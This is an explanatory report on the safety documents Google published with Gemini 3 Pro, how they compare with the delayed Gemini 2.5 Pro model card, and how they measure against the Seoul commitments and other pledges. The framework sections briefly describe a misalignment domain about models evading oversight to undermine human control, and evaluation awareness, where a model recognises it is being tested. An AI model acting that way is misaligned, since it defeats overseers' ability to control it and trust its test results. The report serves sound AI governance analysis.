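# Gemini 3 Pro's Safety Documentation at Launch and How Outsiders Judged It

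## What did Google publish when it released Gemini 3 Pro?

Gemini 3 Pro is a large language model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. It takes text, images, audio and video as input and responds in text. Google released it on 18 November 2025. In *Gemini 3 Pro*, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked it first among the 147 models it tracked at the time.

Google published two safety documents with Gemini 3 Pro, a model card and an FSF report. A model card is a developer's short public document on a model's design, uses, limits and safety results (some companies call theirs a system card). The FSF report covers only severe risks and is named after the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's own rules for finding and managing such risks in its strongest models. Outsiders had reason to look for both documents because Fortune (2025) had reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro,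 the previous model in the line, still had no model card, despite the disclosure promises Google made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments).

### The two documents

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long, plus a cover. Google DeepMind wrote it for developers who build products on the model, and most of it covers what inputs the model accepts, where it is available, how it scores on standard benchmarks and which uses Google forbids. The card also has a section on ordinary content safety, with results from automated tests and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful or unsafe behaviour from a model. The last page, on severe risks, consists of a table, a short verdict and a link to the FSF report.

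Google DeepMind reserves the right to revise its model cards and has revised this one. The current copy includes results for Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning that Google held back on launch day for further safety testing, but the cover still gives only "November, 2025". Readers need an older copy to see what Google disclosed on launch day.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has 25 numbered pages. Its contents suit readers who want to check a judgement, such as safety researchers or regulators, more than those choosing a model for an app. For each type of risk, the report gives the danger level Google DeepMind tested for, the verdict, the test method and the results. It then summarises the findings of outside organisations that evaluated the model at Google's invitation. Later pages cover safeguards, and an appendix covers evaluation awareness,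 which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can make test results less representative.

Google DeepMind says on its safety web page that the reports contain the full results and the model cards summarise them. Google's launch announcement linked to the card but not to the report, so readers who started there had to go through the card to reach the report.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

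Google DeepMind published version 1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and version 2 on 4 February 2025. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the first version made Google DeepMind the third frontier AI company to adopt such a framework. Version 3, which Google DeepMind applied to Gemini 3 Pro, followed on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the model's launch.

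The central concept is the Critical Capability Level (CCL). In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a CCL is a capability level at which, without mitigations, a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3 sets CCLs in four risk domains:

- **CBRN** (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks). The CCL concerns uplift, which is the extra help a model gives someone attempting harm, compared with what they could do without it. A model reaches the level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
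- **Cybersecurity.** The wording is similar, with high-impact cyber attacks in place of weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model can change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, again with severe harm as the reasonable result.
- **Machine learning research and development (ML R&D).** There are two CCLs here. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the "automation" level if it can fully do the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

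A fifth area, misalignment, covers models that pursue aims their developers did not intend and become hard to control. Its two CCLs describe a model with enough awareness of its own situation, and enough ability to evade oversight, to undermine human control. Google DeepMind calls this part of the framework exploratory and sets no explicit rule for accepting or rejecting a model based on it.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains what changed in version 3. Google DeepMind added a CCL for manipulation, extended its safety reviews for advanced ML R&D capabilities to cover large-scale internal use as well as public launches, and sharpened the CCL definitions to single out the most critical threats. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind describes this last change as a move from measuring capability in isolation to estimating the additional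 harm a model would cause in the real world.

That move makes it harder to compare Gemini 3 Pro with earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off a CBRN warning under the old rules, while Gemini 3 Pro did not set one off under the new rules, so the different results don't necessarily reflect a difference between the models.

### From threat model to launch decision

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could plausibly contribute to severe harm. For cybersecurity, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Specialists then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google DeepMind uses this kind of work to derive the CCL, which it defines as the minimal set of capabilities a model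 would need to cause the harm.

Google DeepMind relies on early warning evaluations because no laboratory test measures "additional expected harm at severe scale". These evaluations test for capabilities relevant to a CCL, to give notice before a model reaches it. Google DeepMind runs them for the first external release of a new frontier model and repeats them for later versions that show meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. The testers try to equip the model with the kinds of tools and supporting software that outside users would probably build around it, because without them it could score lower than it would in use.

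Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on these evaluations, below the CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. For ML R&D, it may base the threshold on evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work rather than on test scores, because it doubts that anyone outside Google would put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

A model can pass the alert threshold and still be below the CCL. Suppose, for example, that a hacking test has 100 tasks, and experts judge that a model would have to solve about 80 of them to give attackers the help described in the cyber CCL. Suppose also that models gain up to 25 tasks between assessments. The alert threshold should then be 55, because a model that scores 55 could have a successor that scores 80 before the next assessment. A model that solves 62 tasks is 7 above the alert threshold and 18 short of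 the CCL. Its developer can release it, but now has to examine the remaining margin more closely.

The real procedure is less simple than this because a CCL describes a harm in words, with no score attached. When a model meets an alert threshold, Google DeepMind analyses how close it is to the CCL, consulting internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan, which may include extra safeguards or just more frequent testing. The final judgement includes a safety margin to allow for the limits of the tests and threat models. If the evidence doesn't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, Google DeepMind labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds mitigations.

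Under Google DeepMind's acceptance rules, a model below every CCL poses an acceptable level of severe risk for further development and deployment, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe-risk scenario. Google can still release a model that reaches a misuse or ML R&D CCL, but only after making a safety case (a reviewable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level) and deciding that the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it, are secure enough. The recommended security level is 2 for the three misuse domains, 3 for acceleration and 4 for automation, on a scale that follows one from the research organisation RAND. The rules also allow Google to treat the added risk of its own release as low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

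Whether a model reaches the CCL therefore matters a great deal. The framework requires no safety case for a model below it, and Google DeepMind concedes in the same document that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### The result for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind ran its full suite of early warning evaluations and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL. It did meet one alert threshold, in cybersecurity.

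| Domain | CCL assessed | Alert threshold met? | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 | No | No |
| Cybersecurity | Uplift level 1 | **Yes** | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (exploratory) | No | No |
| ML R&D | Acceleration level 1; automation level 1 | No | No |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2 | None stated | No |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met an alert threshold for the same cyber CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older test set but none of the 13 in the newer, harder set from start to finish, so Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the CCL itself. Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place for cyber and, as a precaution, for CBRN. It deemed the model acceptable for deployment, and Google approved the launch through what the report calls its "internal decision making processes". The report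 does not identify who took part.

### Launch day, 18 November 2025

The model card became public before the model did. A Hacker News discussion of 18 November, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), links to an archived copy of the file from Google's server, time-stamped 11:11 UTC. The commenter who posted the link wrote that Google had "accidentally pushed" the card early and had since taken it down. In a second thread, also titled *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), another commenter quoted the file's internal title, which included the date 18 November 2025 and the label "v2". Google had evidently prepared the card for release that day and published it a few hours early.

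Other records from the same day also describe the withdrawal. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, a thread on the social network Bluesky, copied the benchmark scores and noted that the original address no longer worked. He found an archived copy about an hour later and ended the thread with Google's official launch. Someone else uploaded a mirror of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) with a note, timed at 13:16 Central European Time (12:16 UTC), saying that Google had published the file and then "yanked" it. These accounts come from onlookers, and Google's launch post does not mention the episode. The word "accidentally" is a commenter's interpretation.

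*Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune article stamped 11:00 a.m. Eastern Time (16:00 UTC), reported both the official release and an "early-morning leak" of the card. The article came just under five hours after the archived copy.

*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model on behalf of Google and Google DeepMind. Its safety paragraph named several outside testers and referred readers to the model card for more information, so a model card was again an official part of the release. The post described the release as a "preview". Google's release stages are experimental, preview and general availability, and models in the first two can already be open to the public. This preview went to everyone in the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users by Google's count.

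The card's text has changed slightly since the leak, though its verdicts are the same. The mirrored early copy says the manipulation results "did not near alert thresholds", while the current card makes the weaker claim that the results do "not reach" those thresholds. Google DeepMind's FSF report uses the weaker wording in its summary table and the stronger wording in its detailed results.

The FSF report is harder to date because its cover gives only the month. The leaked card referred to it by name, which shows that Google planned to publish it but not that it was already public. The technology news site The Stack covered the launch in an article that describes Google's announcements as made "today". The article links to the report and quotes its findings on biology, chemistry and instrumental reasoning, so the report was online on 18 November. The article gives no hour, so it is unclear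 whether Google published the report with the announcement or later that day.

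## Why was Google criticised over Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card?

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety document until 16 April, when it released a short model card. Detailed test results followed on 28 April. Critics objected to the delay, to how little the first card contained, and to Google's refusal to say whether any government had tested the model. In their view, Google had broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

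### What Google had promised

Google was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Some later press reports mistakenly date the summit to February 2024.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the government's text. The commitments are voluntary, and three of the eight numbered ones bear on the Gemini dispute:

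- **Commitment I (risk assessment).** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, and in particular before deployment. They should also take their own tests and those of outsiders into account "as appropriate". The possible evaluators include independent organisations and a company's home government.
- **Commitment VII (public transparency).** Companies will be open with the public about how they carry out commitments I to VI. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate.
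- **Commitment VIII (outside involvement).** Companies will explain "how, if at all" external actors, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks of their models. The same goes for judging whether a company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. This commitment has no exception.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the exception in commitment VII in the same words as the archived copy, so the copy appears reliable on that point.

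None of the three commitments sets a deadline for publication. The only date in the text applies to the safety frameworks, which companies promised to publish before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google DeepMind had published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, so it kept that promise early.

The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google this is the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The text does not define "deployment", and much of the later argument depended on what that word meant.

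An opening paragraph lists some existing best practices that the companies also agreed to follow, including publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The phrase "publicly report" does not cover risk assessments there, and any duty to disclose those has to come from commitment VII. Press accounts often merge this practice with the numbered commitments and describe a single pledge to "publicly report" risk assessments.

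Google had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it joined other AI companies in a set of voluntary pledges to the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies commit to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A model is in scope if it is more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and the examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of the time. Each report should cover:

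- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities
- limitations in performance that affect how people should use the model
- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

Companies may leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose. This pledge has no deadline either. The companies intended it to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so under its terms it did not end when the administration changed in January 2025.

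Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, cite a third promise, the G7 code of conduct of October 2023, under which Google agreed to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell within the scope of the Seoul and White House commitments by Google's own description, since Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

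### From release to full report

The dates for most of the steps below come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the activist group behind the parliamentarians' letter. The rest come from reporting by Fortune and TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", with no model card |
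| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google tells TechCrunch that it has published no card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that the card is still missing |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
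| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI UK releases the parliamentarians' letter |

The criticism started soon after the release. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, noted that Google's announcement never mentioned safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. The article argued that if Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, it might carry the same risk. Without a model card, it added, outsiders could not tell whether Google had checked.

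On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was on its way. But the spokesperson did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that evaluates advanced models) or its American counterpart had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. There was reason to ask, because UK AISI had received earlier generations of Gemini.

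The model card of 16 April did not end the criticism. It was short, at six pages according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, or eight according to TIME. TIME found only a brief section on safety tests, and PauseAI found no mention of external testing.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He wrote on X that the missing results suggested Google had not finished its safety testing, or that it had finished but now meant to withhold results until the model reached all its users. Google's statements contradict the first explanation, but the card did not contain enough information for readers to decide between the two.

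Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it would publish a fuller report when the final version of the model became available, and would do so "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then not publish separate results for specialised versions, such as those tuned for coding or cybersecurity, even though tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour.

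The 28 April document contained much of what critics had wanted. According to TIME, Google concluded in it that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. By then, the public had been using the model for almost five weeks.

Google also first mentioned "third-party external testers" on 28 April, but did not identify them. PauseAI found that the technical reports published between April and June did not name the testers or state whether a government had taken part.

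### The "experimental" defence

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's fullest explanation to TechCrunch on 3 April. As TIME later summarised it, Google uses limited experimental releases to collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch. Google would publish the model card at that launch. Doshi also said that Google had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

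This is partly reasonable. A developer that expects to change a model may not want to describe an early version in detail, because the description could soon be out of date. A small trial with selected users would also expose far fewer people to any problem the tests had missed.

Days before Doshi spoke, however, Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, so its release was not limited in that way. In a post on X, the company said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The argument about changing models is also weak here, because PauseAI describes the preview version, which the April card covered, as essentially the same as the experimental one.

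Doshi's statement that the tests were complete answers the fear that Google had released an untested model. It also means that Google had results on 25 March and chose not to publish even a summary of them. The "experimental" label explains that choice, but Google could still have published a summary. Google later published the card while the model was still in preview, so it did not follow its own rule of waiting for the production launch.

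### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, on 29 August. Press reports said 60 parliamentarians had signed it. The campaign's page, PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), lists 63 from more than ten political parties, and four civil society organisations. The parliamentarians include Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

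The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked the company to do the following:

1. Define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.
2. Commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports for all future releases.
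3. Name the government agencies and independent organisations that test each model, and give the exact dates of their testing.

These requests correspond closely to the gaps in the Seoul text. The first would have stopped Google from using the "experimental" label as a defence, because any model open to everyone would count as deployed. The second would have set the missing deadline. The third goes further than commitment VIII, which does not explicitly require names or dates. The requests also gave outsiders a specific standard for judging Google's conduct when it released Gemini 3 Pro less than twelve weeks later.

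A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google told Nolan that it stood by its testing and reporting processes. Google's reported replies did not include the definition or the timeline that the signatories had asked for.

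Google confirmed to TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but said that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The spokesperson's general statement about safety checks could therefore be true even though the government's testers had no chance to examine the model before the public used it.

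AI developers had faced complaints about late access before. At the UK's first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to allow testing of their systems before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give UK AISI pre-deployment access.

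### Did Google break its commitments?

In its briefing, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of commitment I and explicitly violating commitment VIII. It does not cite commitment VII, on public transparency, although that fits the complaint about a late model card better than commitment I does.

Commitment I is about assessing risks, so publishing an assessment late does not breach it. Google said it had tested the model before release, and its critics produced no evidence to the contrary. UK AISI's late access is more of a problem, because its findings could not have informed the decision to release the model on 25 March. But the commitment is only that companies "should" consider outside results "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The UK government is also not Google's home government under the text's definition. TIME did not report when the other three organisations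 received the model, so at least one may have tested it before release. This evidence does not show that Google broke the wording of commitment I, but if no outsider saw the model before the public did, Google made little use of the external evaluation that the commitment encourages.

Google's conduct is harder to defend under Commitment VII. The company did not publicly invoke the exceptions for risk or commercial secrets. It relied on the model's release stage, which the commitment does not mention as a reason for withholding information. Google's best defence is that the commitment has no deadline, and that it did publish a card after 22 days and detailed results after 34. But a promise of transparency is of little use if a company can choose when to keep it. People need safety information when deciding whether to use a model, and governments need it when deciding whether to act. Google's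 delay defeated that purpose for several weeks, but it is difficult to call the delay a clear breach of the commitment's wording.

The charge under commitment VIII is the strongest. A company that used no outside testers could satisfy this commitment by saying so, because the wording is "how, if at all". Google instead left direct questions unanswered in April, published a first card with no mention of external testing, and then referred to testers without identifying them. The public did not learn until late August, from a magazine, that UK AISI had been involved. A reference to "third-party external testers" hardly explains how anyone was involved, and it doesn't indicate whether those testers included a government, though Google could argue that the commitment doesn't require a separate explanation for each model or a list of names.

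The "experimental" defence is weaker under the 2023 White House pledge, which applies to "public releases" regardless of what counts as deployment. Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, so the release was public under any ordinary reading. However, this pledge also sets no deadline, and Google eventually published evaluation results, so it was again late but did not refuse outright. Its policy of one full report per model family could cause more trouble in the long run, since the pledge covers every significant new release within scope, and a later model in the same family could easily qualify.

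### Was Google a fair target?

Other companies that signed the Seoul commitments had done no better, and some had done worse. TIME reported in August that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool for online research, 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to Google's first card.

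Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations too, and had chosen Google because it was close by. That is a reasonable basis for a British campaign, since members of the UK parliament have more influence over a lab in London than over one in California. But it makes the letter poor evidence of how Google compared with its competitors. A reader who knew only about the letter might conclude that Google was the worst offender, when xAI had published nothing about a model that had been out for weeks. Campaigning hardest against a company that publishes late is also risky if companies that publish nothing receive less attention.

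The comparison doesn't excuse Google, because each company made the Seoul commitments on its own behalf and none of them depends on what competitors do. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also an unusually important release. The writer in Transformer acknowledged OpenAI's lapse over Deep Research but could think of no more significant model that a company had released without any safety information.

Miller and Bankston both saw the wider pattern as a reason for legislation. Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept failing to meet their own promises, lawmakers would have to set and enforce transparency requirements. In the UK, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He then became technology minister, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation. Google released Gemini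 2.5 Pro the following month, and the British parliamentarians who objected could hold it only to voluntary commitments.

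## Did the Gemini 3 Pro documents arrive on time, and did they keep the Seoul commitments?

Google published both safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the day it opened the model to the public, so they were on time. The Seoul commitments set no deadline and mostly concern what a company does and discloses, so publishing on time doesn't show that Google kept them. On the public evidence, Google met four of the eight commitments and partly met three. It disclosed too little for outsiders to judge the remaining one, on internal accountability.

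### The two releases compared

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | 25 March 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Label at release | Experimental | Preview |
| First model card | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Detailed severe-risk results | 28 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Lag for card | 22 days | None |
| Lag for detailed results | 34 days | None |
| Outside access before release | Not for UK AISI; dates unknown for other testers | Yes, to an earlier version |
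| General availability | 17 June 2025 | Never |

Google published its findings about Gemini 3 Pro's risks the day it released the model, so people could read them before deciding how to use it. A commenter on AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter credited Google with supplying the model card and safety results at release "rather than a month later".

Outside testing also came earlier. Google DeepMind says that external testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and that their findings informed its decision on the CCLs, so the testers must have had access before the launch. The parliamentarians had asked for exact dates, but Google DeepMind gives none, so readers can't tell how long the testers had with the model.

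The testers also tested a slightly different model from the one Google released. Google DeepMind compared the two and found no material change in capability, which makes this a smaller concern, but readers have to rely on the company's own comparison.

### Why the "preview" label matters

In April 2025, Google treated Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documents as due only once the model became generally available. Under that rule, Google would never have had to publish any for Gemini 3 Pro, which never became generally available.

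Google Cloud's documentation lists only one version of the model, with the launch stage "Public preview" and a discontinuation date of 26 March 2026. The changelog for the Gemini API, the service through which developers build on Google's models, records an earlier shutdown on that service, on 9 March (Google, 2026). The changelog runs to October 2026 and has a general-availability entry for "gemini-3-pro-image", a separate image generator, but none for Gemini 3 Pro.

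Gemini 3 Pro was a preview for its entire 111 days on the API. Google replaced it with another preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, 2026). A company that replaces one preview with another can indefinitely delay general availability and any report that depends on it.

Gemini 3 Pro was widely available despite its "preview" label. Google DeepMind lists the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Mode in Google Search among the places where people could use it. In January 2026, Google redirected the API name "gemini-pro-latest" to it, so developers who asked for the latest Pro model received the preview.

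Google's labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro had been just as unreliable. Google's changelog lists a preview version with billing on 4 April 2025, while free users could continue with the experimental one. Both version names ended in "03-25". According to a footnote in a later edition of the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the model first called "Preview" now appears as "Experimental (03-25)". By this later naming, the April card described the experimental release, although Google had earlier said there was no card because the release was experimental.

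All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a republished TechCrunch article from April 2025, notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash also had no model card, even though it was already generally available.

In November, Google no longer used the release stage as a reason to delay its safety documents. In the FSF report, Google DeepMind describes the preview as "acceptable for deployment", using the word "deployment" much as the parliamentarians wanted, though it did not adopt their definition as a rule.

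### Deep Think

On launch day, Pichai and his colleagues announced that safety testers would get Gemini 3 Pro's more capable Deep Think mode before subscribers to Google's most expensive plan did. Holding the mode back for testing is in keeping with commitment I.

Google disclosed very little about the Deep Think results. The current model card has one sentence on the mode under content safety and another under severe risks. In both, Google DeepMind describes the results as "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The word "original" suggests that it added these sentences after launch, but the card has no revision date, so readers can't tell whether Google published the results when it released Deep Think or later.

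There was good reason to want more detail. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the previous Deep Think, built on Gemini 2.5, had reached the CBRN CCL, although further analysis showed that it had not. Extra reasoning time had therefore already made a difference in a severe-risk domain.

The missing detail matters most in cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already met the alert threshold and the verdict rested mainly on its failure to solve any of the 13 newer challenges. "Consistent" could mean that Deep Think also solved none, or that it solved one or two without changing the experts' verdict. The FSF report does not include the scores that would settle this.

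### The eight commitments applied to Gemini 3 Pro

The verdicts below are based on the wording in AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments and on what Google has published. Much of the evidence is Google's description of its own work.

| Commitment | Evidence for Gemini 3 Pro | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks, including before deployment | Internal and external tests before launch | Met |
| II. Set risk thresholds and check models against them | Written CCLs, all checked, but few details on the scores that trigger alerts | Partly met |
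| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Safeguards tied to CCLs in the framework, with a general description in the report | Met |
| IV. Set out what happens if a model crosses a threshold | A written process, which this launch did not put to the test | Met |
| V. Keep investing in better methods | Harder cyber tests, a new manipulation study and a revised framework | Met |
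| VI. Assign internal roles and resources | Approval through unspecified internal processes | Cannot be judged |
| VII. Be open with the public about I to VI | A detailed report on launch day, with gaps on thresholds and governance | Partly met |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders are involved | An account of outside testing, but little on outside review of the framework | Partly met |

Under **Commitment I**, companies should also consider how well their safeguards work. Google DeepMind says it expects its cyber safeguards to "substantially reduce the risk posed", and that internal and external red teams continually test its safeguards. It doesn't publish the results of those tests. This leaves a gap in the evidence, but the commitment is only to carry out the assessment. Publication falls under commitment VII.

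**Commitment II** is harder to satisfy. Under the Seoul text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but an outsider can't do this for Gemini 3 Pro. In ML R&D, for example, Google DeepMind says the model's total score was "substantially below the alert threshold" but doesn't give the threshold. For the CCLs themselves, readers have to rely on the judgement of Google DeepMind's experts. The text allows companies to define thresholds by capability, so a verbal definition is legitimate. But Google DeepMind could have published the alert thresholds, at least in domains where doing so would not help an attacker.

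Under **Commitment IV**, companies promised to deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds. Google's framework makes an allowance for models that add little to the risk from those already public. This could let Google release a model that is dangerous in absolute terms because its competitors had already done so. The allowance played no part in the published case for Gemini 3 Pro, which reached no CCL, but it would be difficult to reconcile with the promise if Google relied on it for a later model.

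The only evidence on **commitment VI** is one sentence about internal approval of the launch. Google DeepMind doesn't name a committee or a responsible executive, or explain who could have stopped the release, so the public can't tell whether its internal controls are strong.

This is also why Google only partly met commitment VII. Timing is no longer a problem, and the launch-day report contains far more than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did. But the commitment also applies to thresholds and governance. Its exceptions for risk and commercial secrets could cover the questions Google DeepMind used to test for knowledge of weapons, but they don't obviously cover the role of whoever approved the launch. Google DeepMind doesn't say what it left out or which exception applied, and neither document mentions whether Google shared the withheld detail with the US government.

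**Commitment VIII** covers outside involvement in testing models, reviewing the safety framework and checking that the company follows it. Of these, Google DeepMind made the most progress on testing. It explains how it chose the external testers, says they used their own methods, and summarises what they found in each domain. The FSF report refers to them only as "third party evaluator(s)", but Google's launch post named several, including UK AISI. PauseAI had called Google's silence about government testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro an explicit violation, but that charge would not apply to Gemini 3 Pro.

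Google provides much less on the other two parts. Google DeepMind says it considered whether the external tests had revealed flaws in its risk process and concluded that the tests "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". But this is Google DeepMind's own reading of the testers' work, and a test of a model's hacking skills is not an audit of the company's rules. The company's *Frontier Safety* web page mentions involving external parties "where required or appropriate". Google DeepMind does not say in either statement who, if anyone, outside Google checks that it follows the framework.

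The same commenter on Zvi's newsletter suggested having known testers confirm on launch day that Google had described their basic findings correctly, even if their full reports took longer. This would let readers rely less on Google's word without delaying a release.

The model card also covers capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, so Google kept its separate promise to report on these from the first day.

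### No fixed timetable

Google published its November documents on time by the definition of deployment in the parliamentarians' letter, PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). But neither the model card nor the FSF report sets a timeline for future releases, which the signatories had also requested. Google DeepMind's framework determines when the company must test a model, which is different from when it must publish the results.

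In April 2025, Google described a policy of publishing one full report "once per model family", which may still explain some of its behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model in its family, so the policy called for a full report, though Google published it earlier than required. When Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the severe-risk tests but provided only a quick summary. Without a published timetable, readers can't assume that the next model will come with a report as full or as prompt as Gemini 3 Pro's.

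### Which legal duties applied?

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and covered Gemini 3 Pro from its first day. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. Google had also signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act.

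METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what following the code might involve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer and warns that it may not fully comply with the code. The template has the developer complete a full risk assessment and a detailed model report before putting a model on the market. The developer sends the report to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and publishes summaries. An earlier version of the template called for public summaries only "as necessary".

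The main EU deadline in November 2025 was therefore for a report to a regulator, the AI Office. Google could have met it without publishing a 25-page report on launch day, and the public documents do not show whether Google sent the AI Office a report in time.

A "preview" label would probably not have exempted Google from the EU rules. The Act applies to models that companies supply commercially, whether or not users pay. METR also cites Commission guidelines that treat everything a company develops from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after it reaches the market.

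California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is closer to what Google did. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. However, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, just over six weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

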